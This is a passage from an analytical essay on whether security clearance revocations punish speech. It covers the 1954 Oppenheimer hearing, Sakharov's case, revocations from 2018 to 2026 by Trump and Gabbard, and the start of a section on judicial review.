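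Oppenheimer's advice influenced the board's judgment most clearly in the third finding. The board rejected the most serious allegations of misconduct. It found that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer had neither openly opposed the hydrogen bomb project nor refused to cooperate. But other scientists knew he had been against it, and he never told them he had changed his mind. The board thought this had hurt recruitment, and that the project would have moved faster if he had "enthusiastically supported" it. Gray and Morgan concluded that he had affected the country's security "whatever the motivation".

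By this reasoning, an adviser could become a security risk by giving unwelcome advice and then failing to campaign for the policy he had opposed. The board said, perhaps sincerely, that nobody should be tried for his opinions, but its third finding made sense only if Oppenheimer's attitude counted against him. His lawyers, led by Lloyd Garrison, asked how any scientist could advise the government on those terms.

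Evans dissented, finding nothing in the testimony to show that Oppenheimer had hindered the hydrogen bomb. He pointed out that the government had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, when he was more of a risk. He thought refusing clearance now would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country".

### From enthusiasm to character

Nichols (1954) sent Oppenheimer the board's report on May 28 and explained that he would make his own recommendation and that the Commission would decide. Scientists were already protesting that the board had punished an opinion. In his recommendation of June 12, Nichols insisted that he was not relying on Oppenheimer's opinions. He used Oppenheimer's hydrogen bomb testimony only as evidence about his truthfulness, and relied mainly on the Chevalier affair, the Communist associations and obstruction of security officers. But he also argued that Oppenheimer had become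 less valuable as a consultant, partly because he had lost his "scientific objectivity" through an interest in politics. It is hard to see how Nichols could have reached that conclusion without considering the content of Oppenheimer's advice.

The Commission voted 4-1 on June 28 and published its decision the next day. Its majority opinion (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954) cited "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and associations with Communists that went beyond "tolerable limits". The majority said that Oppenheimer had been entitled to his view on the hydrogen bomb and that neither the Commission nor the Gray board had attached importance to it. The claim about the board was plainly wrong, given the board's third finding.

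The case against Oppenheimer's character consisted mainly of six incidents. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, answered each of them in *Dissenting Opinion of Henry De Wolf Smyth* (1954). He accepted that Oppenheimer's lie about Chevalier was inexcusable but thought the other evidence thin.

| Incident | The majority's account | Smyth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Chevalier approach | Oppenheimer lied to Pash in 1943 about an attempt to obtain atomic secrets | He had told one admitted lie, eleven years earlier, and had done nothing similar since |
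| Rossi Lomanitz, a former student | He supported Lomanitz's return to the project in 1943, then testified that he would not have done so had he known Lomanitz was an active Communist; he had known | His memory failed; he had sent the 1943 letter to the officer with whom he had discussed Lomanitz's politics |
| Rudy Lambert, a party official | He suggested in 1943 that he did not know Lambert, but later admitted meeting him at least six times | The contradiction depended on a garbled transcript |
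| Bernard Peters, a physicist | He wrote to a newspaper contradicting his testimony to Congress about Peters | He was defending Peters's right to teach, not taking back his testimony |
| Glenn Seaborg's letter | He testified that he had not known Seaborg's view in 1949, although Seaborg had written to him | He had no reason to hide a letter that he later handed over; Seaborg raised no objection at the next meeting |
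| Joseph Weinberg, a physicist | He told the FBI in 1950 that he had not known Weinberg was a Communist, but had said so in 1943 | The contradiction depended on the same garbled transcript |

Smyth was probably too generous about some of the six incidents, since an official reading them together could reasonably conclude that Oppenheimer was not fully truthful when friends or students were in trouble. But four of them concern what he knew or said about Communists in 1943, and the Seaborg incident reintroduced the hydrogen bomb debate as a question of honesty.

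The deeper disagreement was over the meaning of "security risk". Smyth thought character and associations mattered only if they made it more likely that secrets would leak. Investigators had followed Oppenheimer for much of eleven years, opening his mail and listening to his calls, and had found no sign that he had ever revealed a secret. The majority thought disregard of the security rules was disqualifying in itself, especially in someone with such wide access. That view is reasonable for an agency that has to predict behavior, but it gives officials much more room to use old incidents against someone who is unwelcome for other reasons.

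The four commissioners who voted against Oppenheimer gave different reasons. Zuckert (1954), in *Statement by Commissioner Zuckert*, wrote that the combination of incidents persuaded him, though no single one would have. Campbell (1954), in *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Campbell*, treated the vote as an appeal and deferred to the Gray board and Nichols. He voted to uphold a recommendation that had relied on Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb, even though he called those opinions irrelevant.

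In *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Thomas E. Murray* (1954), Murray defended the right to dissent more strongly than anyone else in the majority. He argued that a government can demand a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm, and may not penalize "dissent in thought and utterance". He then defined loyalty as obedience to the security rules and declared Oppenheimer disloyal for breaking them. No other commissioner or board member called him disloyal.

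### Wiretaps, withheld files and Strauss's vote

Oppenheimer had more formal rights than most people who went before a loyalty board. He knew the charges, had four lawyers, called his own witnesses and could cross-examine the government's. Campbell and Zuckert both cited these procedures as proof of fairness, but other parts of the process undermined his rights.

The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. It had bugged the office where he went for advice after first seeing the charges, and it tapped telephones before, during and after the hearing. The historian Priscilla McMillan counted at least 273 wiretap reports that an FBI liaison officer delivered in the first half of 1954 to Strauss or to Roger Robb, the trial lawyer presenting the Commission's case. Strauss used the reports to advise Robb on tactics. He later told the FBI that knowing Oppenheimer's moves in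 advance had been "most helpful".

The Commission also withheld documents. It refused Garrison's request for the records of the 1947 clearance. Robb, however, could have documents declassified during the hearing, sometimes in the middle of cross-examination, and then confront a witness who had not seen them for years. In its final decision, the Commission no longer relied on the hydrogen bomb advice, so it needed to show that Oppenheimer was untruthful, and some of its evidence came from his failure to remember details under this kind of questioning.

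Robb and the board also spent the week before the hearing going through the investigative files together, without the defense. Garrison had no clearance, so he had to leave the room when classified matters came up. He was partly responsible, because he first decided not to apply and did not send in the papers until late March, about two weeks before the hearing, although Robb's clearance took eight days.

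Strauss was both accuser and judge. According to the online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he chose the board members for their likely votes, recruited Robb and pressed people to testify against Oppenheimer. He then voted on the case. Nichols, who had signed the charges, reviewed the board's report and recommended what the Commission should do. Oppenheimer's lawyers did not see that recommendation until the Commission published it. The Commission also refused to hear oral argument, so they could not answer the revised case against him.

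In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's responsibilities, vacated the decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and that the failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance or whether he had been truthful about Chevalier. She remarked, however, that historical evidence pointed less to a genuine concern for secrets than to a wish to discredit him in debates over nuclear policy.

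The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) called the process flawed and referred to later evidence of bias. Some conservatives objected, and The American Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer* argues that the Commission was right to revoke the clearance. This is compatible with the order's findings on procedure, because an unfair hearing can still reach a correct result.

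### The lies and the timing

The Chevalier affair is the best evidence that the decision was a security judgment. Oppenheimer lied to a security officer about an attempt to obtain atomic secrets while he was running the wartime laboratory that held them, and he stayed friends with Chevalier afterward. Under a rule that resolved doubt against the individual, an official with no stake in the hydrogen bomb debate could have refused him clearance.

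Oppenheimer's reasons for lying are still unclear. He said he had wanted to protect Chevalier, but the false story made Chevalier look worse. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* cites internal FBI records of a 1943 account that involved his brother, Frank. Protecting Frank would be a more understandable motive, but it would also mean Oppenheimer was still hiding part of the story in 1954.

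Later research has strengthened the doubts about his candor. Herken, and separately John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, concluded that Oppenheimer had belonged to a secret Communist Party group at Berkeley until about 1942. He always denied having been a member. His biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin think he was close to the party but never joined, and the disagreement depends partly on what membership meant in an informal group of professors. Haynes and Klehr also found that Soviet intelligence had tried to recruit him and failed, which is strong evidence against Borden's accusation.

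This evidence bears more on whether the decision was right than on why officials made it. The Gray board did not find that Oppenheimer had been a party member, and the Commission said that his early associations did not control its decision.

The timing suggests punishment. Army security officers knew about Oppenheimer's Communist ties in 1943. The Commission, which included Strauss, cleared him in 1947, after he had admitted the Chevalier lie to the FBI. By late 1953 the standard had become stricter, but he had also spent four years opposing powerful people on weapons policy, and one of them, Strauss, now ran the Commission. The Commission's majority said the hearing had brought out facts it had not known. Those facts could justify the final vote, but they cannot explain the suspension, which came four months before the hearing. Oppenheimer's visit to Chevalier in Paris cannot explain it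 either, because Eisenhower had already ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and government secrets.

Fear of Joseph McCarthy, the senator leading the hunt for Communists in government, explains part of the timing. Polenberg (2002), in his introduction to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an abridged edition of the transcript, argues that in December 1953 the administration was less worried about secrets than about an attack from McCarthy. McCarthy had asked the FBI about Oppenheimer that May, and by December Borden's letter was circulating in the government. Officials who ignored it could have seemed to be protecting a spy. This explains Eisenhower's haste well, but it doesn't explain the hydrogen bomb charge or how far Strauss went to win.

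Opposing the hydrogen bomb was not enough by itself to make someone lose a clearance. None of the other seven advisers at the October 1949 meeting lost theirs over it, and Isidor Rabi, who had called for a pledge not to build the weapon, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the committee. Oppenheimer had more influence than the others and, unlike them, a past that his opponents could use. The critic Diana Trilling, who read the full transcript for her 1954 essay *The Oppenheimer Case*, at first suspected his motives for opposing the bomb. She came to believe that the government had reinvestigated him because a dominant faction disliked his way of thinking.

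The officials' motives also differed. Zuckert and Murray may well have voted on security grounds as they understood them, and there is little sign that Gray was acting on a personal grudge. Strauss is a different case. Most likely, the government would not have reopened the file in 1953 without Oppenheimer's advice and the enemies it made him, and it would have had much more trouble winning if he had not lied about Chevalier. If so, the case began as a punishment, even though some of the people who decided it judged it honestly.

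### Why revoke a consultancy that was about to expire

The Commission had used Oppenheimer three times in two years, for a total of six days. Nichols doubted that it would have used him much more even if nobody had questioned his clearance. As Rabi said at the hearing, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him." The Commission could have let his contract end on June 30 and declined to renew it.

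Gray and Morgan wrote that "in good sense" they could have recommended simply not using Oppenheimer, but they felt that the regulations required an answer about his clearance. According to Time, they also worried that he would keep receiving classified documents and that other departments would keep relying on the Commission's clearance.

Zuckert also argued that if the Commission let Oppenheimer's contract lapse, the question of his clearance would come back as soon as another agency asked for him. He pointed out that Los Alamos was still sending Oppenheimer detailed reports on weapons, and that a government science committee had just written asking for his help with an important study.

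This is a sensible reason to settle the matter if Oppenheimer was a danger, but an official who wanted to end his influence would give the same reason. Zuckert emphasized that scientists looked to Oppenheimer for leadership and that agencies consulted him on broad questions of policy. Letting his contract lapse would have ended one job, but by formally denying him clearance, the government told every agency and laboratory not to consult him on secret work.

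The negotiations before the hearing make the security explanation less convincing. In early March, Strauss told Garrison that he would try to have the charges withdrawn and the clearance temporarily restored if Oppenheimer resigned. Garrison instead proposed restoring the clearance and not using Oppenheimer before it ran out in June, but Strauss and Nichols refused. Neither arrangement would have given Oppenheimer much new access to secrets. They differed mainly in whether he would appear to concede that he was unfit.

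Strauss could have defended his position by arguing that a restored clearance, even an unused one, would look like an exoneration and help Oppenheimer return under a later administration. But by then the dispute was largely about reputation. Oppenheimer cared about his reputation too. He wrote in *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954) that he had no wish to remain an adviser if nobody needed his advice, but could not accept the suggestion that he was unfit for public service.

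### Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his access to secret work in 1968. In 1961 he had objected to a new series of nuclear tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rebuked him in front of other officials for meddling in politics, but Sakharov kept his job working on weapons.

In 1968 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, an essay that warned of nuclear war, criticized missile defenses and called for an end to censorship. It circulated in typescript and appeared in Western newspapers that July. The minister in charge of nuclear weapons then barred him from returning to the secret laboratory where he had worked for eighteen years. He faced no formal charges and had no hearing. The next year he took a research post at a physics institute in Moscow.

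His case is much easier to classify than Oppenheimer's. He was removed within weeks of the essay, and nobody needed to find an old lie in his file. His open conflict with the state consisted of the essay itself, although a Soviet official could have argued, not absurdly, that a man in such a conflict should not hold the state's weapons secrets.

Oppenheimer gave most of the advice held against him in secret, to the committees that had asked for it, while Sakharov kept his access through years of private objections and lost it when he published. American officials gave Oppenheimer written charges, allowed him lawyers and witnesses, and published a dissent in his favor. He kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study and remained free to write and travel. The Soviet government sent Sakharov into internal exile without a trial in 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan.

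## How to tell punishment from a security judgment: revocations since 2018

Historians needed decades and the FBI's wiretap records to work out how far Lewis Strauss had gone to win the case against Oppenheimer. Much more is public about the revocations since 2018 because President Trump and his officials announced them, usually with reasons and a list of names. The stated reasons can still mislead, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as punishment and what evidence would point to it.

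### A definition and five signs

A revocation is punitive if it would not have happened without the person's speech or associations. The test is whether officials would also have revoked the clearance of someone with the same finances, foreign contacts and record of handling secrets who had never criticized anyone. Criticism need not be the only reason. Oppenheimer's case probably meets the test even though he had lied to a security officer.

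In this definition, "speech" means opinion, criticism and advice. It excludes disclosing secrets to a reporter and lying to an investigator, because an official who revokes a clearance for either is following the adjudicative guidelines. "Associations" means political, professional and family ties, but not, for example, a hidden relationship with a foreign agent.

Since nobody can rerun events without the criticism, outsiders have to rely on signs:

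- Officials give the person's criticism as the reason.
- They skip the normal process of written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal.
- They name people as a group, with no finding about each one.
- They ignore similar conduct by allies.
- The person had little access to lose.

The last sign matters because revoking a clearance that lapsed years ago does almost nothing to prevent leaks, but it still draws publicity that an official can use to shame a critic.

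Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A serious leak may call for speed, and people named together may have done something together. The signs also overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the evidence. For example, a president who posts a list of names has both skipped the process and named a group. The stated reason deserves the most weight, because officials have a strong incentive to make it sound respectable.

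### John Brennan

On August 15, 2018, White House press secretary Sarah Sanders read a statement from Trump revoking the clearance of John Brennan, who had run the CIA under President Obama and become one of Trump's harshest critics on television. According to *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Sarah Sanders* (2018), Trump objected to Brennan's "erratic conduct and behavior", his "wild outbursts on the Internet and television" and his "increasingly frenzied commentary".

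Trump also accused Brennan of making two false statements to Congress. In the first, in 2014, Brennan denied that CIA staff had improperly searched congressional staffers' computer files, but the agency's inspector general found that they had. In the second, he said that the intelligence agencies did not use the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified reports about Trump and Russia, in their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump said that two other senior officials contradicted him.

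These accusations are the best security argument against Brennan, since the personal conduct guideline covers dishonesty. But the 2014 denial was four years old, and Trump had been in office for almost nineteen months without acting on it. Brennan's attacks on the administration were more recent. When a reporter asked whether there was evidence that Brennan had misused classified information, Sanders referred to the statement, which contained no such evidence.

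Trump said he was also considering action against nine other people. Reporters pointed out that everyone he had mentioned was a critic, and asked why the list included no Republicans when Trump's former national security adviser had admitted lying to the FBI. Sanders denied that Trump was going after opponents and said the White House would look at others if necessary. At least two of the nine, the former FBI leaders James Comey and Andrew McCabe, had lost their clearances when they left the bureau, as Fleishman (2018) had reported three weeks earlier.

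Brennan wrote that Trump was trying to "scare into silence others who might dare to challenge him". Fran Townsend, President George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser, says in WRAL's *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan Strikes Back After Trump Revokes His Security Clearance* that Trump's personal involvement made the revocation look political.

The government may never have carried out the revocation. In May 2019, the Washington Examiner's *Trump never revoked John Brennan’s security clearance* relayed a New York Times report that the White House had not completed the paperwork. A White House spokesman insisted the order had taken effect immediately, but according to The Week's *Maybe Trump hasn't actually revoked John Brennan's security clearance after all*, the CIA had received no formal instruction. The Washington Examiner (2019) also reported that Senator Rand Paul, who had urged Trump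 to act, said insiders had assured him that Brennan had lost his "need to know" and no longer received classified information. An official who feared what Brennan might do with secrets would presumably have made sure the CIA got the order. Together with the wording of the statement, this makes punishment a much more likely explanation than a security judgment.

### The laptop letter and the March 2025 memorandum

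On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order revoking fifty people's clearances (*Holding Former Government Officials Accountable for Election Interference*, Federal Register, 2025). Forty-nine of them were the surviving signers of a letter that former intelligence officials published in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, about emails that the New York Post said came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The signers wrote that they did not know whether the emails were authentic, but that the episode had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". John Ratcliffe, then the Director of National Intelligence, said there was no intelligence to support this (Tucker, *Trump moves to revoke clearances of ex-intel officials who signed letter*, 2025).

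In the order, Trump said the signers had "willfully weaponized the gravitas of the Intelligence Community" to influence the election. He was objecting to a published opinion. He did not allege that the letter had disclosed a secret, and he noted that the signers had first sent it to the CIA's prepublication review board. Naming them as a group is only weak evidence of punishment, since they had all signed the same letter. The process is stronger evidence, because Trump made the revocations effective immediately and gave the Director of National Intelligence ninety days to report on any further misconduct and recommend discipline.

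The fiftieth person was John Bolton, a former national security adviser to Trump. Trump wrote that Bolton's memoir was "rife with sensitive information" and had risked exposing classified material. Carelessness with secrets is an ordinary ground for revocation, and Trump's first administration had gone to court over the book in 2020. Bolton was also a prominent critic, and Trump gave him no more of a hearing than the others, but his revocation is much easier to defend as a security judgment.

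Two months later Trump named fifteen more people. In a directive to agency heads dated March 21, Trump (2025), in *Memorandum on Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information*, gave a single reason for all of them, that their access was "no longer in the national interest". The list included:

- Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, all of whom had run against him
- Elizabeth Cheney and Adam Kinzinger, former Republican members of Congress who had investigated the attack on the Capitol of January 6, 2021
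- Fiona Hill and Alexander Vindman, who had testified in his first impeachment
- Letitia James and Alvin Bragg, New York officials who had taken him to court
- Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, who later sued and regained his access

Trump added "any other member" of Biden's family.

He did not mention criticism, so the first sign is missing. But these people had held very different jobs, some outside the federal government, and they have no known security problem in common. Biden's relatives were listed only because they were related to him. The others had run against Trump, investigated him, testified about him or worked for his opponents. It is hard to think of a security review that would have produced this list.

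### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

Christopher Krebs ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect election systems, during Trump's first term. Trump fired him in 2020 after he said the presidential election had had no technological problems, according to The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* (2025).

On April 9, 2025, Trump revoked any clearance Krebs still held. He wrote in the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* that Krebs had "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". Krebs was right about the election, and assessing its security had been his job. None of the other cases has a stated reason so plainly about speech.

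Trump's other main charge was that Krebs's agency had pressed social media companies to suppress conservative views. The agency did pass reports of alleged election falsehoods to those companies, and people who care about free speech had reason to object. But this complaint about how Krebs had used his office had little bearing on whether he would protect secrets. Trump also ordered a review of Krebs's time in government to look for any "unauthorized dissemination of classified information", so the search for a security violation began after the penalty.

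In the memorandum, Trump also told agencies to suspend the clearances of anyone at "entities associated with Krebs" while they reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest. These entities included SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs was an executive. Trump made no allegation against the company's staff. They would have kept their access if a colleague had not made statements about an election, so their suspensions meet the definition of punishment more clearly than almost any other case.

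On the same day, Trump suspended any clearance held by Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who had criticized him anonymously in 2018 and later under his own name. The suspension also covers Taylor's associates, including people at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025).

### The Gabbard list

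On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, published a memorandum revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them of politicizing intelligence, failing to safeguard classified information, falling short of professional standards of analysis, and "other conduct detrimental to the trust and confidence" that access requires. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) noted in a letter to Gabbard that she had accused the group of "some or all" of this conduct, and asked for the evidence on each person. Campbell and Lillis, in *Tulsi Gabbard revokes security clearances*, found no specific evidence of wrongdoing in the memorandum.

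Mishandling secrets is a proper reason for revocation, but nobody outside Gabbard's office could tell which of the 37 she was accusing of it. None of the thirteen adjudicative guidelines covers poor analysis. A manager who thinks an analyst has slanted a report can correct the report, reassign the analyst or start disciplinary proceedings. Gabbard treated a dispute about the quality of analysis as a security risk, much as Dulles did with John Paton Davies's reports on China.

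Many of the 37 did have a political connection. Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* reports that some had worked on the intelligence agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and others had signed a letter supporting the first impeachment inquiry into Trump. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, had drawn attention to the letter a month earlier and noted that some signers still held clearances. After Gabbard's announcement she wrote, "Thank you, Tulsi! MORE SCALPS." The overlap is hard to explain by chance, though Loomer's satisfaction does not prove what Gabbard intended. Some people on the list had neither worked on the assessment nor signed the letter, and why they were included is still unknown.

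The normal process does not seem to have been followed. Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, learned that he was on the list when a friend wrote to commiserate. *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026) describes a revocation with no warning, interview or specific allegation. Agencies also had little notice. Axios' *Own goal* (2025) reports that Gabbard's office emailed them at 7 p.m. on August 18 and that she made the announcement at 3:53 p.m. the next day.

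One of the names belonged to a CIA officer working under cover. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accidentally outs undercover CIA agent*, Gabbard apparently did not know this, and the CIA did not know that she would publish the list. Her office said it had notified the CIA and that agencies had ample time to respond. She wrote that the president had directed the revocations, but Lowell's *Tulsi Gabbard Did Not Alert White House Before Revoking 37 Security Clearances* cites three people who said that she had not informed the White House beforehand and that no paper trail linked the revocations to Trump. Gabbard's team disputed this too.

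Trump administration officials told Axios that nearly a dozen of the 37 were potential witnesses in the Justice Department's criminal investigation of Brennan. They included people who had objected to putting the Steele dossier in the 2017 assessment, a position the administration now shared. A careful effort to punish one side of that argument would have spared them. Gabbard's office probably chose at least some people for their connection with the assessment, without checking what each had argued. That would still be punishment under the definition, because association is enough.

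### Frank Kendall

The case of Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under Biden, is the hardest to classify because the government accuses him of an actual leak. On August 7, 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced on X that Kendall had lost his access for an "unauthorized disclosure of classified information regarding Air Force One's capabilities". Kendall had commented to reporters on the Boeing 747 from Qatar that Trump now uses as the presidential plane. He had said it had "a lot of shortfalls" compared with the existing Air Force One, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Faces Embarrassing Legal Fight After Air Force One Blowup*.

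If Kendall disclosed a secret, revoking his clearance was an ordinary security judgment, however much the administration disliked him. He denies that he did, and told CNN that he knew nothing about the plane and had only pointed out that one year and $400 million of work would not produce the same result as five years and $2 billion. Qatar gave Trump the plane after Kendall had left office, so he could not have learned about its conversion as Secretary. But he would have known a lot about how a presidential plane is supposed to be protected. Someone with that knowledge can reveal a weakness with a comparison that seems obvious to him, so Kendall's denial could be sincere but still wrong.

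The process was poor. According to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026), Parnell's post was the only contact Kendall had received from the Pentagon by mid-August, and officials had not told him which information they considered classified. A suspected leak can justify cutting off someone's access at once, but a suspension would have done that, and the Pentagon went straight to the penalty of revocation.

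Kendall had criticized Trump since leaving office. In July 2025 he published an essay in the New York Times accusing Trump of using fear to suppress dissent, and he kept his clearance for another year. General criticism had evidently not been enough for him to lose his access, so his remarks about the plane probably prompted the revocation. They embarrassed the president and, according to the Pentagon, also revealed secrets.

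The administration's other actions over the plane are equally ambiguous. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed New York Times reporters who had written about the jet's security, then withdrew the subpoenas after a federal judge criticized the department's legal work, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he’ll sue Trump administration* (2026). Officials would want to find the reporters' source whether they believed someone had leaked or wanted the coverage to stop.

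The administration had been more forgiving of its own people. In March 2025, senior officials discussed military plans on Signal, a commercial messaging app, in a group that accidentally included the editor of The Atlantic. The administration announced no revocations over the chat. Nextgov's *Trump fires head of NSA and Cyber Command* (2025) reports that when Trump fired the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) weeks later, Senator Mark Warner called it "astonishing" to dismiss someone who had not been involved in the chat. The comparison with Kendall is imperfect, because the officials had added the journalist by mistake and maintained that none of the messages were classified. But Kendall also says his remarks were not classified, and the government has not identified the secret he is supposed to have revealed. Until it does, at least to a judge in private, his case could be either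 a punishment or a security judgment.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, lost a clearance three months later, with no sign that he was being punished for speech. The Energy Department ended his Q clearance in mid-November 2026, shortly after he resigned over reports about his personal relationships. CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* describes one of the women as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, though Huang has said he does not believe she was a spy. According to Khaama Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Loses U.S. Security Clearance*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the clearance had depended on Huang's job and that there were no plans to restore it, although Nvidia had reappointed him. A clearance normally ends when the job does, and a possible foreign intelligence contact is a standard reason for caution. Trump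 had publicly supported Huang's return to the company.

### The administration's case

The administration's strongest argument is that former officials have no claim to secrets. In his 2018 statement on Brennan, Trump said that former officials had traditionally kept their access so that their successors could consult them, and as a professional courtesy. The first reason no longer applies if nobody in the government wants to consult Brennan, and a president does not owe courtesy to someone who regularly attacks him on television. The need-to-know rule also supports the argument, since a retired official with no government work does not need classified information.

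Trump and his allies also argue that critics exploited their access to sensitive information. Trump wrote that former officials should not use "real or perceived access to sensitive information to validate their political attacks". In a 2018 release, Sen. Rand Paul's office accused Brennan of "monetizing and making partisan political use of his clearance". The laptop letter is a better example of this than Brennan's television appearances. Its signers cited their intelligence careers as a reason to believe them, and voters could not check what they knew. They implied that Russia was probably involved, and no evidence has emerged that it was.

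The third argument is that these people politicized intelligence. *First 100 Days* (2025), a news release from Gabbard's ODNI, presents the revocations as a way to restore objective analysis after officials had "abused public trust for political purposes". In *President Donald J. Trump Directs Suspension of Security Clearances* (2025), the White House promised to stop tolerating "partisan actors who exploit their positions for political gain". This is a serious concern in principle, because a president who suspects analysts of slanting their reports against him will stop reading them, and the country will be less safe.

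The argument about former officials would justify a general rule, such as ending everyone's access at retirement unless an agency requests an exception. Trump said in 2018 that he was reviewing the practice as a whole, but he announced a list of critics. Even if an official is free to withdraw a privilege from anyone, they can still choose their targets out of spite.

The charge of trading on access has a similar weakness. A retired CIA director's authority on television comes mostly from having been CIA director, and revoking a clearance does not change that. The accusation of politicizing intelligence might be true of some people on Gabbard's list, but she would have needed evidence about each of them, and she published none.

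### The end of Trump's briefings in 2021

Trump's critics have to explain why a Democratic president did something similar to him. In February 2021, about two weeks after taking office, Biden told CBS that Trump should not receive the intelligence briefings former presidents traditionally get. He cited Trump's "erratic behavior", using the adjective Trump had used about Brennan, and said Trump might let something slip.

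Biden's decision to deny Trump intelligence briefings shows several signs of punishment. Biden made it himself, without any formal process, about the man he had just beaten in an election, while other former presidents kept their briefings. He said his concern had nothing to do with the attack on the Capitol a month earlier, but it is hard to believe that Trump's false claims about the election played no part. A former president with the same habits who had conceded gracefully might well have kept his briefings.

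Biden did have a more relevant reason than criticism, though. In 2017 Trump had told the Russian foreign minister about sensitive intelligence from an American ally. Presidents can lawfully disclose such things, but Biden could reasonably worry that Trump would do it again. Biden also acted only against Trump and left his staff, relatives and supporters alone. On balance the decision looks less like a punishment than the Brennan revocation does, though Biden gave the public little evidence to judge by.

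Trump ended Biden's access in February 2025, citing a special counsel's report on Biden's handling of classified documents. That was at least as good a security reason as Biden had offered in 2021. But Trump also wrote that Biden "set this precedent", and the Associated Press' *A look at those Trump has targeted* describes the decision as payback. Trump then added Biden's family to the March memorandum, which went well beyond anything Biden had done to him.

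### Who actually lost something

Many of the people on these lists had little or no access to lose. Zaid, who represented eight signers of the laptop letter, told Tucker that he did not think many of them still had clearances. Lillis reported in *Trump revokes security clearances of former officials* that many were long retired. Trump wrote in the order that several had held clearances and CIA contracts when they signed, but they had signed more than four years earlier. One woman on Gabbard's list said she had not held a clearance for over a decade (Salon, 2025). For people like these, revocation mainly harmed their reputations, because the government had publicly called them untrustworthy.

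Kendall has more at stake. He told CNN that he would lose some income and some opportunities.

Serving officials lost the most. Gabbard also terminated any government contracts or employment the 37 had, according to The Daily Wire's *Tulsi Yanks Security Clearances of 37 Intel Officials Over Russiagate*. Barnes and Haberman reported in the New York Times that at least three senior officials lost their jobs: Shelby Pierson, who had warned Congress about Russian interference in the 2020 election; the undercover CIA analyst; and Vinh Nguyen, a data scientist at the NSA. At least two others on the list worked for Congress, and the House Democrats objected that an executive official was interfering with another branch's staff.

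Nguyen had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vinh Nguyen*, and was developing AI systems to improve how the agency collects foreign communications. The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Ignored Plea From Acting NSA Director to Not Purge Top Mind* reports that the agency's acting director had asked Gabbard not to remove him. Nguyen had worked for the Director of National Intelligence at the time of the assessment of the 2016 election, and a conservative website had recently mentioned this. The government lost his expertise, and he has since become a senior fellow for AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

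Employers felt the effects too. In the March memorandum, Trump told agencies to notify any private company through which one of the fifteen had obtained a clearance. Fewer than ten SentinelOne employees held clearances, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* (2025), and the company promised to cooperate with any review. Krebs did not answer when asked whether he had an active clearance. He resigned within two weeks, according to a list of links in Beihl's *Chilling Trump Order Seeks Retribution Against Former CISA Head Who Pushed Back* (2025). There is no public evidence that SentinelOne asked him to leave, but his presence put his colleagues' clearances at risk.

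## Whether courts can examine the motive for a revocation

Mark Zaid, the whistleblowers' lawyer whom President Trump named in his March 2025 memorandum, sued and got his clearance back in January 2026. Few people who think they lost a clearance as punishment could do the same. Judges are often willing to review whether officials followed the required procedure, but they have mostly refused to examine why officials made a particular security decision, and the government argues that courts may never do so.

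### Five rulings between 1955 and 1959

The Supreme Court ruled for five people whom the loyalty and security programs had forced out of their work. Each time, the justices found a narrow fault in how officials had acted and avoided the constitutional question. None of the rulings depended on whether anyone had meant to punish the employee.

John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine, had no access to secrets, but the Loyalty Review Board reopened a loyalty case he had won and barred him from federal employment for three years. Peters wanted the Court to rule that the government could not brand him disloyal on the word of informants he could not question. In *Peters v. Hobby* (1955), the Court left that question undecided and held that the board could hear appeals only from employees who had lost, so it had no power to reopen his case. Eisenhower had already abolished the board, and other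 agencies could keep using secret informants.

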